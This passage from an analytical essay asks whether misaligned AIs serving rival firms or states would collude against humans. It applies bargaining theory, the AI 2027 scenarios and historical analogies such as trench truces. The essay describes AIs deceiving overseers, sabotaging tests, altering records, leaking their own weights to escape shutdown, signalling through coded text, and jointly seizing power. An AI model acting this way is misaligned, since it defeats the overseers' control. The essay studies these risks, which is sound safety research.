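The formula treats the AIs as N separate enemies, which is the point in dispute. If they pooled their efforts, P would rise and N would fall to 1. The formula also assumes that each AI wants everything. An AI that mainly wants to run without interruption could get nearly all it wanted from a modest share of the world's computers, so it would have little to gain from a final war.

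Two AIs might cooperate for a time even if each wants complete control. Suppose they can either defeat the humans together and toss a coin for control, or betray each other and let the humans shut both down. If each values only its own control, the coin toss is worth half as much to it as certain control, and the shutdown is worth nothing. They would be indifferent between the two only if each disliked the other's victory as much as it valued its own, because the coin toss would then also be worth nothing on average.

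Defenders of the battle-royale argument reply that shutdown is not the only alternative. One of the AIs might help the humans defeat the other and hope to become more powerful than the humans later. This brings back the three-sided game, where any two parties could ally against the third.

A more hopeful argument is that some AIs would be partly aligned, wanting much of what people want. These AIs would agree with people, and therefore with one another, more than purely self-interested AIs would. They could form a coalition around human interests, and the remaining AIs might form an alliance of convenience against it. Supporters compare the two sides to the Allies and the Axis in the Second World War. But the Soviet Union fought alongside the democracies without sharing their political values, and their alliance broke up soon after victory, which weakens the comparison.

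The hope also requires loyalty to vary among AIs. If a shared fault makes all of them thoroughly disloyal, none will side with humans. The best reply is that similar training could also leave all the AIs partly loyal, and people might then have many allies.

### Why rational parties fail to settle

Both camps need an account of when hostile parties reach a deal and when they fight, and political scientists have one for states. War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should usually be a settlement that both prefer. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why leaders nonetheless fail to find it. The philosopher Goldstein applies the same reasoning in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* to conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human-level power. He leaves out vastly stronger AIs because they would lose almost nothing by fighting people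 and so would have no reason to bargain.

Suppose two sides dispute resources worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each side can expect 40 from fighting, so any peaceful division that gives both more than 40 is better for both. Fearon's main explanations for why sides still go to war are private information and the inability to make binding commitments. He also considers stakes that the parties cannot divide.

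Private information matters because each side knows its own strength and determination better than its opponent does, and has a reason to exaggerate them. In the example, if each side believed it had a 70% chance of winning, each would expect 56 from war. No division of 100 can give both sides 56, so they would fight. More generally, no peaceful division satisfies both sides if

(A's estimate of its own chance + B's estimate of its own chance) × (share of the resources that survives a war) > 1.

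Two AIs might suffer from this less than people do. Earlier work showed that computer agents that can read one another's programs can escape a prisoner's dilemma, for example if each runs a program that cooperates only when the other's program would cooperate in return. That work mostly assumed that the agents had no secrets about their strengths or aims. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, by DiGiovanni and Clifton, extends it to agents that have private information and can disclose it conditionally.

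The practical difficulty is proving that a disclosed program is genuine. An AI could hand over a harmless copy and keep a different version running elsewhere. If the rival tests the copy in a simulation, the copy might detect this and change its behavior. Showing the real program could also be dangerous, since the rival might find a weakness in it. A trusted third party could certify the program, but the most likely candidates are the companies that run the computers, and AIs plotting against humans could hardly ask them without exposing the plot.

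Bargains between AIs and humans look worse on this count. Goldstein notes that people find AI abilities hard to measure, cannot easily interpret how AIs reach their decisions, and have no earlier wars with them to learn from. AIs and humans may also draw different conclusions from the same data. Some people may assume that an AI will always be docile and so see no need to bargain with it. Developers can test an AI as often as they like, which no general can do with an enemy army, but this helps less if the AI can tell when it is being tested.

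Commitment problems can cause war even when both sides have full information. The clearest case is a shift in power. Suppose humans and AIs must divide 100 units this year and another 100 next year. A war this year would settle both divisions but destroy a fifth of the total. Humans would have a 90% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 10% chance next year.

Fighting now is worth 0.9 × 160, or 144, to the humans. Keeping the peace would give them at most 128, with 100 this year and 28 next year, because by then the AIs could expect 72 from a war and would accept no less. The humans therefore fight, although both sides would do better with a peace that gave the humans 60 next year. That peace would give the humans 160 in total and the AIs 40, compared with 144 and 16 from war. The AIs would be willing to promise those terms now, but nothing would make them keep the promise next year.

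Goldstein expects such shifts in power because AI abilities grow with computing power and data, sometimes in sudden jumps, and because AIs may help to improve their successors. He also points out that some bargains would themselves shift power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes weaker, and is then less able to enforce whatever it received in return. Humans who allow an AI to improve itself make it stronger, and are then less able to hold it to its side of the bargain.

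Rival AIs would face power shifts too. If one motor maker plans to upgrade its purchasing agent in spring and the other in autumn, the agent due for the autumn upgrade has a reason to act before spring. A joint successor would remove this problem, because two AIs that had merged could not overtake each other. But the AIs would first have to solve the alignment problem that their developers had failed to solve, so that the successor reliably pursued an agreed mixture of goals. They would also have to stop each other from sabotaging the design. Superintelligent AIs might manage all this, but for weaker AIs these difficulties leave a serious gap in the argument that they would form a bloc.

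Humans also have trouble making credible commitments. A company that promises to keep an AI running may go bankrupt or change its mind, and the AI cannot sue. Goldstein suggests giving AIs property and contract rights, which would make trade possible and peace more valuable. These rights would make human promises easier to believe, but they would not stop an AI that had become much stronger from breaking its own promises.

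Enemies that cannot make peace may still limit their fighting by relying on what Goldstein, following the economist Thomas Schelling, calls *focal points*. These are conspicuous lines, such as a river or the difference between soldiers and civilians, that each side expects the other to respect. They work best when they apply to both sides. AIs may have no civilians or cities that humans could spare in return for the AIs sparing theirs, and the AIs' data centres may stand inside human cities. Two AIs could probably find mutual limits more easily with each other than with people, since each would have data centres, stored copies and an electricity supply to lose.

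*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* reports that Fearon found indivisible stakes a less convincing explanation for war. Most disputes involve several issues, so one side can give way on one issue in return for another, and the parties can even draw lots. AIs could do the same if the loser accepted the result, so indivisibility looks like another commitment problem. Two AIs could divide computers in any proportion. The hardest stake to divide between humans and AIs is final control, because humans either can overrule an AI in the last resort or cannot.

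The comparison favours the AIs overall, but mainly because of abilities they may not have. If AIs can prove what software they are running and what they will do, they can make agreements with each other that humans cannot join. Without this ability, their promises to each other are no more reliable than their promises to people, and none of the three sides has an inherent advantage.

### How alike misaligned goals would be

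Advocates of setting AIs against each other often assume that misaligned AIs would have random goals, but Hubinger expected the goals to look random to people while varying little from one training run to another. Training methods have *inductive biases*, meaning that they favour some solutions over others that would score equally well. If they favour goals that are simple or quick to compute, two developers who use similar methods may get the same substitute for the goal they wanted.

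He also noted that if developers used a disloyal AI to help build the next one, it could pass its goals on.

Another argument for similarity is that rival countries have usually built much the same weapons at any given time. Most fighter aircraft of the First World War were biplanes with cloth-covered frames, and the main fighters of the Second were mostly metal monoplanes. Two hostile militaries might similarly train their AI commanders by much the same method, each believing its own was safe. The commanders would fight each other as long as they were loyal, but they could share a hidden fault.

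The pattern has exceptions. The Manhattan Project built two different atomic bombs at the same time because its scientists did not know which would work better, and developers who have not yet found a reliable way to align their AIs might likewise try several approaches at once. Similar designs may also produce different goals, just as people with nearly identical brains and broadly similar upbringings disagree about politics and religion. Nobody has measured how much the goals of advanced AIs vary between training runs, so neither side of this dispute can be very confident.

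Similarity between the AIs also matters less than the dispute suggests. AIs with unrelated goals could still unite if they could make binding promises, and AIs with matching goals could fight, as the tonnage-buying agents do. But AIs that reasoned alike could predict each other more easily, which would make a bloc easier to form, and they would be more likely to become disloyal at the same time.

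The argument that misaligned AIs would form a bloc applies only if more than one agent is misaligned at the same time. If only one is, it might find human accomplices, but it has no disloyal AI to ally with.

If agents become misaligned independently, they may have different goals and become disloyal months apart. A disloyal agent would have to work out which of the others were also disloyal, and if it approached a loyal one by mistake, that agent could report it to its own firm. The battle-royale argument and the appeal to institutions both fit this case well. The disloyal agents could still form a bloc, but only if they could identify one another and make agreements they could trust each other to keep.

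In a correlated failure, each agent can guess from its own misalignment that the others are probably misaligned too. Approaching them is then much less risky, and there may be no loyal AIs left to object. The argument that the agents would form a bloc is much stronger in this case, even if they are only moderately capable.

Goldstein suggests using a wide range of AI designs so that AIs find it harder to act together. This makes a general revolt far less likely but isolated betrayals much more common. Suppose ten agents each have a 10% chance of becoming disloyal. If the same fault would cause this in all of them, there is a 10% chance that all ten become disloyal and a 90% chance that none does. If they become disloyal independently, the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is about 65%. Variety therefore helps only if the other agents or their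 principals can contain a single disloyal agent.

### Three ways rivalry might outlast loyalty

The rivalry between two motor makers might still divide their agents even after both agents had stopped caring about their firms. This could happen if training had made the rivalry part of the agents' own goals, if the agents depended on their firms' computers, or if the firms rewarded them for informing on each other.

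If training has made the rivalry an agent's own goal, whether it would join a pact with a rival depends on how strong its hostility is. In the loyalty model, an agent that subtracted three quarters of the other agent's gain from its own valued a peaceful seizure at 1 instead of 4, so it would still accept if refusing brought it nothing. Hostility alone therefore blocks a pact only when it is total, though a milder dislike can make it easier to keep the agent out.

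The same hostility is dangerous when there is no plot to prevent, because the agent would give up 7 tonnes of its own wire to deny the other agent 10. Some writers have suggested making the hostility total by training one AI to want the exact opposite of what another wants. That would rule out an alliance between the two, but it would require far better control over an AI's goals than developers have. Developers with that much control would do better to train the AI to be loyal.

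Goldstein suggests a gentler way to attach AIs to existing human states, by giving each one a strong national identity, and perhaps some legal and political rights, so that it identifies with its state and not with other AIs. An AI might keep this identity even after it stopped obeying its government, as a patriotic rebel does, and might still refuse to conspire with foreign AIs. But the attachment would at most protect the AI's own country, and might make the AI more willing to harm other countries. It would also add little safety if a single fault could weaken both the attachment and the AI's obedience.

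An agent that runs on its firm's servers has a reason to keep the firm solvent even if it has no loyalty to the firm, because a bankrupt firm may sell the servers and delete what is on them. An agent that cared only about its own operation might therefore bid against a rival firm's agent as hard as a loyal one would. Military AIs might have an even stronger reason to help their side win, since defeat could destroy the data centres they run on.

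This kind of division lasts only as long as the agent cannot run on other machines. The rival's agent could offer to host a copy of it, or the two could jointly take control of both sets of servers. Dependence also ties the agent to the machines more than to their owners. An agent in a failing firm might do better to help the rival take over if the rival promised to keep it running. Firms can make escape harder by guarding the agent's parameters and limiting its network access. The best argument for relying on hardware is that people can inspect and secure a building more easily than they can verify an AI's goals.

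Rewards for informing would make each agent a threat to the others' plans. Suppose a successful plot is worth 100 to each member, a failed plot is worth nothing, and the firms offer 30 to any agent that reports the plot. An agent does better to report if it thinks the plot has less than a 30% chance of success. If twenty agents are in the plot and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that all of them stay silent is only about 12%, so even an agent that would like the plot to succeed should take the reward.

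Suppose instead that the agents share a disposition, so that there is a 10% chance that all twenty would report and a 90% chance that none would. Silence is then the likely outcome, and an agent that knows this has little reason to report. The incentive to report also shrinks as the potential gain from staying silent grows, because few rewards that a firm could offer would compare with permanent control of a large part of the economy. Reporting would be even less likely if models protected each other without any reward, a possibility that experiments on peer preservation are designed to test.

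Monitoring creates another risk because an AI has to read a hidden message to detect it, and the message may contain a persuasive case for joining the plot.

The informer must also believe that it will get its reward. A firm that learns of a plot among its agents may decide to retrain or delete all of them, including the one that reported it. This problem is worst for copies of the same model, because evidence that one copy has plotted is also evidence against the copy that exposed it. A firm could promise to preserve any informer and build a record of keeping such promises. But it might then have to preserve an AI that it had good reason to think was disloyal, and the agents would know how tempted the firm would be to break its promise.

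## Scenarios in which the AIs of rival states reach terms

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American government hands control of its nuclear missiles to a computer called Colossus, then learns that the Soviet Union has built a similar machine, Guardian. The computers ask for a link, work out a shared language and soon exchange material their makers cannot understand. When the two governments cut the link, the computers use their missiles to force the governments to restore it. The computers then merge and rule both countries.

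Jones's computers join forces while their governments are still rivals, but the computers have little to bargain over because they have nearly the same task, which is to prevent an attack. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed fictional forecast, gives the AIs of two rival states different goals and describes the bargains they make.

In the forecast, the American company OpenBrain is racing the Chinese company DeepCent. By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, which does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned. It favours succeeding at tasks and advancing AI research, and it treats its developers' rules as an annoying constraint. Safety researchers find signs of this misalignment, but DeepCent is only two months behind, and a committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the model. The story has a different ending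 for each of the two ways the committee could vote.

### The race ending

The committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, around the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4, and American officials come to rely on Agent-5's advice. China offers large concessions in return for a pause, but the President refuses because America is winning. By early 2028 DeepCent has its own superhuman model, DeepCent-2, which is also misaligned. It recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. The two AIs have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans.

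Neither agent is loyal at this point, so the conflict they inherited is over, but they keep up the appearance of it because it is useful. Agent-5 persuades American commanders that China is building terrifying weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing about the United States. Each government responds by letting its AI run new factories with little regulation, which gives both AIs an industrial base and an army. By the end of 2028, Agent-5's factories make a million robots a month.

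In 2029 the AIs propose a peace treaty. The governments believe they are ending the arms race and replacing both AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which will want America, China and everyone else to flourish. International monitors watch as each country replaces its chips. Consensus-1 actually pursues a mixture of the two AIs' own goals. This settles the conflict between those goals without a war, and neither AI has to trust the other because Consensus-1 has replaced them both. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its expansion.

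The reconciliation test would be misleading here because the AIs' visible rivalry ends when their governments make peace, just as it would if both AIs were loyal. The test works only if the principals settle their own dispute, and in this scenario the AIs wrote the settlement.

### The slowdown ending

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 communicate, and researchers question isolated copies about their past work. The copies tell contradictory lies, so OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. It then builds a new series of models, beginning with one that reasons in English so that people can read its plans. By April 2028 the series has produced Safer-4, which is superintelligent and loyal to its overseers.

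OpenBrain loses its lead because of the delay, but the American government compensates by transferring other companies' computers to it. OpenBrain then has half of the world's computing power for AI, compared with DeepCent's tenth. DeepCent cannot risk slowing down and takes a chance on a quick alignment method, which fails. Its DeepCent-2 is as disloyal as in the race ending.

Safer-4 suspects this, and American diplomats warn their Chinese counterparts at a summit in June 2028. They offer to prove it if China lets them examine the model. China suspects a trick and refuses, but agrees to run tests that Safer-4 has designed. Older Chinese models build and run the tests, which indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged the tests, since it has been in charge of security at the Chinese data centres, and the discussion gets no further.

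A month later DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 without its government's knowledge, perhaps through coded phrases in its public writing that it could later deny. It admits that it cares nothing for China and wants computing power and endless research problems, and it asks what Safer-4 will offer. Safer-4 replies that it is loyal to its American overseers. They divide the resources of space according to strength, with most going to Safer-4.

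As in Fearon's account of war, both sides gain by avoiding the destruction, but the stronger one can demand more. If Safer-4's side would win a war four times out of five, and the war would destroy a fifth of the 100 units in dispute, both sides would prefer any division that gave DeepCent-2 between 16 and 36 units to fighting. Their different interests also make agreement easier. DeepCent-2 has little use for Earth, so it lets Safer-4 do almost anything there, and it will help overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few percent more of space.

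The AIs also write a decoy treaty that appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House. Both countries install Consensus-1, as in the race ending, but here they do so to enforce the secret deal. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup that the AIs have planned for years.

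Here Safer-4 is loyal and still works for its American principals' victory over China, but DeepCent-2 is disloyal and has dropped the conflict it inherited. The two AIs settle the difference between their own aims by dividing space. China's leaders lose their state. The Chinese public gets elections, but within a world government that America plainly controls, and other countries also lose much of their independence.

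Even Americans may lose power. Safer-4 answers to an Oversight Committee of roughly ten to twenty executives and officials, and an appendix to *AI 2027* leaves open whether they would ever give up control. No AI in the story works for Chinese citizens, who survive mainly because the American side wanted Earth kept habitable and DeepCent-2 did not object.

The loyalty model's result that one sufficiently loyal agent protects both principals also fails in this ending. The result assumed that a joint seizure would leave both principals with nothing. Safer-4's loyalty protects America, but it gives Safer-4 no reason to refuse a deal that ruins only China, so Safer-4 willingly takes part in betraying China.

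### How the AIs bind each other

In the slowdown ending, the two AIs do not trust each other at all, so how they enforce their treaty matters more than its terms. They design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and each country gradually replaces its old chips with the new ones. If one side breaks the treaty after replacing 30% of its chips, it has to fight that 30% as well as all of the other side's infrastructure. Either side can hide a few data centres, but once most of its own machines enforce the treaty, those machines will search for the hidden ones.

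The mechanism works less well when one side is much stronger. Suppose that strength depends only on computing power, and that America has 50 units and China 10, as in the slowdown ending. If America breaks the deal after replacing 30% of its chips, it still has 35 units against 25 (the 15 units of replacement chips and China's 10). It loses its advantage only once it has replaced 40%. Until then, DeepCent-2 depends on America's reluctance to fight, as it did before the deal. The AIs could shorten this period by replacing the most important chips first.

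Gatlen's *AI 2027 Response* finds the alliance in the race ending implausible, partly because Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2 when they make their pact and has no obvious reason to share anything. One possible answer is that DeepCent-2 advises a nuclear-armed state and could expose Agent-5's plans. Agent-5 also cares far more about being certain of success than about speed or a slightly larger share, so it has reason to make concessions to a dangerous opponent.

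Gatlen also argues that an AI may fear that its successor will be misaligned, and might work slowly or badly to avoid creating one. Consensus-1 could also turn out misaligned, or one of its designers could sabotage it. AI 2027 addresses these risks by having Agent-4 first learn to read and rewrite the internal workings of AI models. It argues that whoever can reliably align a superintelligence with a set of rules can also align one with a treaty.

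### Few agents and dependent governments

Both endings also depend on there being few parties. The forecast treats the hundreds of thousands of copies of Agent-4 as a single agent, because individual copies do not mind being shut down and the group has few internal factions. In the slowdown ending, the copies lose their shared memory and can no longer keep their lies consistent, so they could hardly negotiate a secret treaty.

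Officials' dependence on AI advice matters just as much. In the race ending, Agent-5 supplies the evidence on which the committee judges it, and in the slowdown ending, DeepCent-2 guards the computers that test it. Each government also learns what was agreed only from its own AI. With a trustworthy way to check DeepCent-2, the Chinese government could have acted on the American warning, and the secret deal would have collapsed.

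### Buterin's criticism and the replies

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, accepts most of the race ending for the sake of argument but disputes its last step. He points out that the leading AI gains almost unlimited power while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the same forecast expects cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with air filters and sensors.

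Buterin estimates that better air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, early warning of infection by 3 and a stronger immune response by 1.5. Together these would cut it by a factor of 18, enough to stop any airborne disease that exists today. The risk that an attack would partly fail could deter an AI that already held a strong position. For such defences to work, Buterin argues, Consensus-1 must not control all local security forces, be able to hack every defence at once, or dominate what people read and hear.

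The argument depends on the defenders having a capable AI. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) replies that they have none in the race ending, because nobody in it works out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The second-strongest AI, DeepCent-2, is part of the plot. He imagines the leading companies absorbing or crushing their competitors in 2028, leaving two centres of power that can shut out the rest of the world if they reach a deal.

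Buterin's objection therefore weakens the case for the quick extermination more than the case for the bargain. Kokotajlo concedes that real events would probably be messier and might look more like a war. He also agrees with Buterin that building a single dominant AI is not the only way forward. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the lead, but only if at least one of them had an aligned AI. He expects alignment work to delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson, a commenter, answers that even a six-month lag seems tolerable, because an AI takeover would require physical infrastructure that takes years to build.

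Davidson also asks why misaligned AIs would deal only with each other, when one could inform on the rest in return for a legally secure reward from people. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter in the same discussion, thinks it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. He adds that people might be unable to judge which AIs were telling the truth. The failed summit in the slowdown ending illustrates this problem. But the secret deal in that ending supports Davidson, because DeepCent-2 in effect betrays its own government to the White House, which knows about the deal and gains from it.

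### A later version with more competitors

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes one of the main assumptions of the group's earlier forecast by placing two American rivals only a month behind OpenBrain. Agent-4, which expects its developers to discover its disloyalty, lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. DeepCent's model, Deep-1, examines the copy and chooses to cooperate. The two AIs then mix hundreds of thousands of their copies throughout DeepCent's operations so that neither can easily betray the other. They are closely related, since Deep-1 is a retrained version of Agent-2, an earlier stolen model from which Agent-4 also descends.

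Competition does help expose the misaligned AI in this version. Two rival companies merge, and the government has Agent-4 and the merged company's AI, Elara-3, test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned. Agent-4 has altered its records and casts suspicion on Elara-3, so human experts find the results ambiguous, but the President still orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down. Agent-4, which by then has an ally in Beijing, leaks its own parameters online and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. A loyal rival at home can therefore expose a disloyal AI but fail to contain it, because states that feel threatened have their own reasons to take it in.

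According to a commenter on the LessWrong page for *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, this story also ends with a treaty enforced by a Consensus-1. The treaty limits Agent-4 to 25% of space resources and Deep-2, the successor to Deep-1, to 50%, and leaves the rest for people to distribute. Humans do better here than in the race ending, but the extra competitors may not be the reason, because the story also makes alignment slightly easier and the American government more competent.

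### Coherence and likelihood

A scenario can show that a sequence of events is internally consistent. Anyone who thinks that AIs with different goals and hostile owners could never unite has to say which step of *AI 2027* is impossible. Buterin's criticism is useful because it identifies such a step, pointing out that defences in the scenario don't improve while medicine advances rapidly. Kokotajlo invited him to write an alternative scenario, which would let others scrutinise Buterin's assumptions in the same way.

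A scenario's coherence is weak evidence that it will happen. If a scenario needs ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening. Other sequences could lead to a similar bargain, so the overall chance of a bargain like this could be much higher. Nobody has measured any of these probabilities, and the number of steps depends on how finely a writer divides the plot.

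The forecasters tested their ideas in war games and considered many other branches, but they compare predicting the strategy of such AIs to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They wrote the race ending because it seemed most plausible to them. They then wrote the slowdown ending by looking for the most likely route from the same vote to a future that humans still control, and they acknowledge that it makes optimistic assumptions about alignment. They therefore consider the slowdown ending less likely than the race ending, even though the vote that separates them is close.

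## Human agents of opposed sides: soldiers, security forces and lawyers

People have long fought, kept guard and argued on behalf of others while having interests of their own, such as staying alive or earning a fee. Records of what they did when those interests conflicted with their orders are better evidence of how delegated rivalry breaks down than an imagined scenario. Soldiers in opposing trenches, security forces that a ruler sets against each other, and lawyers for opposing clients are especially useful comparisons.

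### Truces in the trenches

For most of the First World War, British and French troops faced German troops along a line of trenches about 500 miles long. On many stretches, the two sides avoided killing each other for long periods, a practice known as "live and let live". Unlike the Russian and Japanese troops who fought together in China in 1900, these soldiers defied their commanders.

The main study, *Trench Warfare 1914–1918* by the sociologist Tony Ashworth (1980), uses diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions, averaging more than three sources per division, along with some French and German material. Such sources can show that truces were widespread, but not what share of the line was quiet in a given month. Big battles took up only about a tenth of soldiers' time in combat, according to Pan Macmillan's summary of the book, and soldiers had more choice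 about what to do in the smaller fights that filled the rest.

In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), the political scientist Robert Axelrod used Ashworth's material to argue that opposing battalions, each of about a thousand men and 100 to 400 yards apart, were in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On any one day, a battalion did better by shooting to kill, because that weakened an enemy who might attack later. But both battalions preferred a quiet day to a day of mutual killing. Allied generals, however, accepted equal losses because they expected Germany to run out of men first.

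An example with invented numbers shows why repetition mattered. Suppose a day is worth 3 to a battalion if both sides hold their fire, 1 if both shoot, 5 if only the battalion shoots and 0 if only the enemy does. Breaking a truce gains the battalion 2 that day, but if both sides shoot every day after that, the battalion loses 2 on each of those days. With a week left in the trenches, it would lose far more than it gained.

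About every eight days, a battalion swapped places with one resting behind it. A departing battalion might have been tempted to shoot on its last day, but it could expect to return to the same trenches. Its men also explained the local arrangements to their replacements, so the truce usually survived the change.

Many truces began without discussion. Both sides fetched their food after dark, and the front went quiet at that hour. In some places heavy rain stopped the fighting, which did not always resume when the weather improved. One soldier remarked in 1915 that his side could easily shell the road that brought up the Germans' rations, but the Germans would then do the same to his side. Headquarters soon ended the truces that soldiers arranged by shouting or signalling, and court-martialled several men, but the unspoken truces were much harder to stop.

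Each side also showed that it could hurt the other if it had to. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it. When one side broke the rules, the other often replied with two or three shots for one. These replies could have escalated, but Axelrod suggests that the side that had started the trouble usually let them pass. Gunners had less to fear from retaliation than the infantry did, so infantrymen made a point of being friendly to the artillery's observers and asked new ones not to start trouble.

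### What commanders had to observe

Soldiers became good at looking warlike. They fired at the same targets at the same times each day, so the enemy knew when to take cover. One British gun fired so punctually at seven every evening that a few curious Germans crawled out to watch the shell burst. One unit kept a coil of German barbed wire and sent a piece to headquarters whenever it had to prove it had patrolled no man's land.

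The truces broke down when headquarters began ordering raids, in which between ten and two hundred men attacked an enemy trench to kill or capture the soldiers there. A raid produced prisoners if it succeeded and casualties if it failed, so the two sides could not fake one together as they could gunfire. Headquarters also decided how heavily to retaliate, so the exchanges no longer died down by themselves, and men who had lost friends wanted revenge. British commanders began the raids mainly to show the French that they were doing their share, and had not planned for them to end the truces.

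To restore the conflict, commanders had to observe results that two units could not produce while cooperating, such as men killed or captured. Counting shells or patrols was useless because cooperating units could still fire shells and send out patrols. A company that uses one AI agent to look for faults in another's work similarly learns little from the number of inspections. It would learn more by secretly planting some faults and counting how many the inspector reports, which, unlike the commanders' test, harms nobody.

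Andrew Gelman (2008), in *Methodology as ideology*, disputes Axelrod's account of why soldiers held their fire. He argues that they were not generally in a prisoner's dilemma, because restraint immediately made them safer, so they had a reason not to shoot even if they never met the same enemy again. The political scientist Joanne Gowa had already made this objection in 1986, according to the political science website Good Authority. Seiyama (2018), in *How Was the Cooperative Relationship in Trench Warfare Brought about?*, raises the separate problem that attacks and reprisals kept occurring without escalating, which does not fit a simple rule of repaying each attack in kind.

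The disagreement affects what a principal should do. If Axelrod is right, commanders could have weakened the truces by moving battalions so often that none faced the same enemy for long, but this would have made little difference if Gelman is right. The truces survived the regular changes of battalion, which fits both accounts because Axelrod can explain it by the handover. A principal would therefore be unwise to assume that AI agents will stay in conflict just because they have no memory of each other.

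The soldiers suspended the conflict they had inherited but did not abandon it. They still attacked when ordered to, and the two sides did not revolt together against their generals. The men in the trenches gained most from the truces. Both high commands thought the truces hurt them, but if the war was close to zero-sum, as Axelrod argues, a loss for one command was a gain for the other. It is less clear that civilians gained, since the war continued.

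These soldiers also had countries and families at home, which gave them reasons not to change sides. An AI agent may have no such ties, and it may have little to fear from retaliation if other copies of it are running elsewhere. Truces spread along the front as units imitated their neighbours, but copies of one model could all adopt the same arrangement at once. AI agents would be easier to command in one respect, because their operators can record every action, whereas a general could not tell which of his men were aiming to miss.

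### Security forces that watch each other

A ruler who fears a coup may set up a presidential guard, a militarised police force or a militia to balance the regular army. Political scientists call this *counterbalancing*. In *Preventing Coups d'état*, Erica De Bruin (2018) used new data on security forces in many countries over time, and sixteen case studies, to test whether it works. She found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced, mainly because some soldiers had an incentive to resist. Difficulty in coordinating the different forces mattered less.

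De Bruin's result suggests that people who hope rival AIs will protect them should ask whether some of the AIs would lose from a takeover, rather than rely, as they often do, on the AIs' difficulty in coordinating. A presidential guard, for example, may expect a new ruler to disband it. An agent that expects to lose from a joint takeover will refuse to take part even if it has no loyalty.

De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) examines the risks of counterbalancing. The regular army may resent the new force and attempt a coup because of it. Soldiers who expect to lose a great deal if the other side wins may also keep fighting, so a coup attempt can grow into a civil war.

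A rival force could make a ruler safer while making the country more violent. Suppose, using made-up figures, that the army attempts a coup in 10% of years and half of the attempts succeed, so the ruler falls in 5% of years. If a rival force raises attempts to 14% of years but cuts their success rate to 30%, the ruler falls in only 4.2% of years. But failed attempts rise from 5% of years to 9.8%, and any of them might start a war.

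Other researchers differ on how much counterbalancing helps. A reviewer of De Bruin's book on the website of PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, was unimpressed by counterbalancing's ability to prevent coups and considered this consistent with her findings. The reviewer also asked how much her results depended on how she measured counterbalancing. Jonathan Powell studied a wider range of measures against coups in his doctoral dissertation and concluded that they do prevent coups. But he also found that authoritarian leaders were more likely to face an insurgency when they relied heavily on such structural measures and the risk of a coup was high.

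Creating a rival force can be dangerous because the army may retaliate before the new force is ready. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on research showing that timing is essential. A developer that announced a second AI to police the first could create the same danger, since the first AI, if disloyal, would have a reason to act before the second arrived.

The army and the guard serve the same ruler, so they have no inherited conflict to abandon. Instead, the ruler has deliberately set their interests against each other, much as the owners of the wire firms did when they gave their managers fiercer goals. If this works, it benefits the ruler, whether elected or a tyrant, and a leader who had seized power in an AI-enabled coup could use rival AIs for the same purpose. The population may gain stability, but it also has to live with the ruler who survives and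 with any civil war that follows.

AI systems might be harder to divide than human forces. A guard's officers have careers and pay to protect, and a ruler can recruit them from a different region or family than the army's. Two AIs may not care about rank or budgets, and if developers trained them alike, an offer that wins over one may win over the other. AIs could also coordinate much faster than officers. The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's book notes that plotters who can coordinate extensively beforehand may not need to move troops and can simply announce that they have taken power. If two AIs could agree on a plan in seconds, a loyal system might have no time to resist.

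### Lawyers who know each other

Johnston and Waldfogel point out in *Does Repeat Play Elicit Cooperation?* (2002) that opposing clients seldom meet in court more than once, but their lawyers often do. Gilson and Mnookin argue in *Disputing Through Agents* (1994) that these repeated encounters can help both clients. They begin with an example of two people disputing $100 without lawyers. Each can disclose all the relevant information or hide what is unfavourable, in which case the other must spend $15 to uncover part of it.

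| | Other side discloses | Other side hides |
|---|---|---|
| **Client discloses** | $50 | $15 |
| **Client hides** | $70 | $35 |

*The client's share, after costs*

Each client does better by hiding information, whatever the other does, so both end up with $35 instead of $50. A contract to share information would be hard to enforce, because a client may be sure that the other side is holding something back but unable to prove it to a judge.

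Lawyers with a reputation for openness can help opposing clients avoid hiding information from each other. Each client hires one and reveals the choice at the start, as clients in real lawsuits must. If the other side has hired an aggressive lawyer, the client can still switch to one cheaply. Switching later in the case is expensive because a new lawyer would have to learn the facts. The clients therefore either both disclose or both hide, and both do better if they disclose. A client might press an open lawyer to cheat, but the lawyer will refuse as long as a damaged reputation would cost more than the client can offer.

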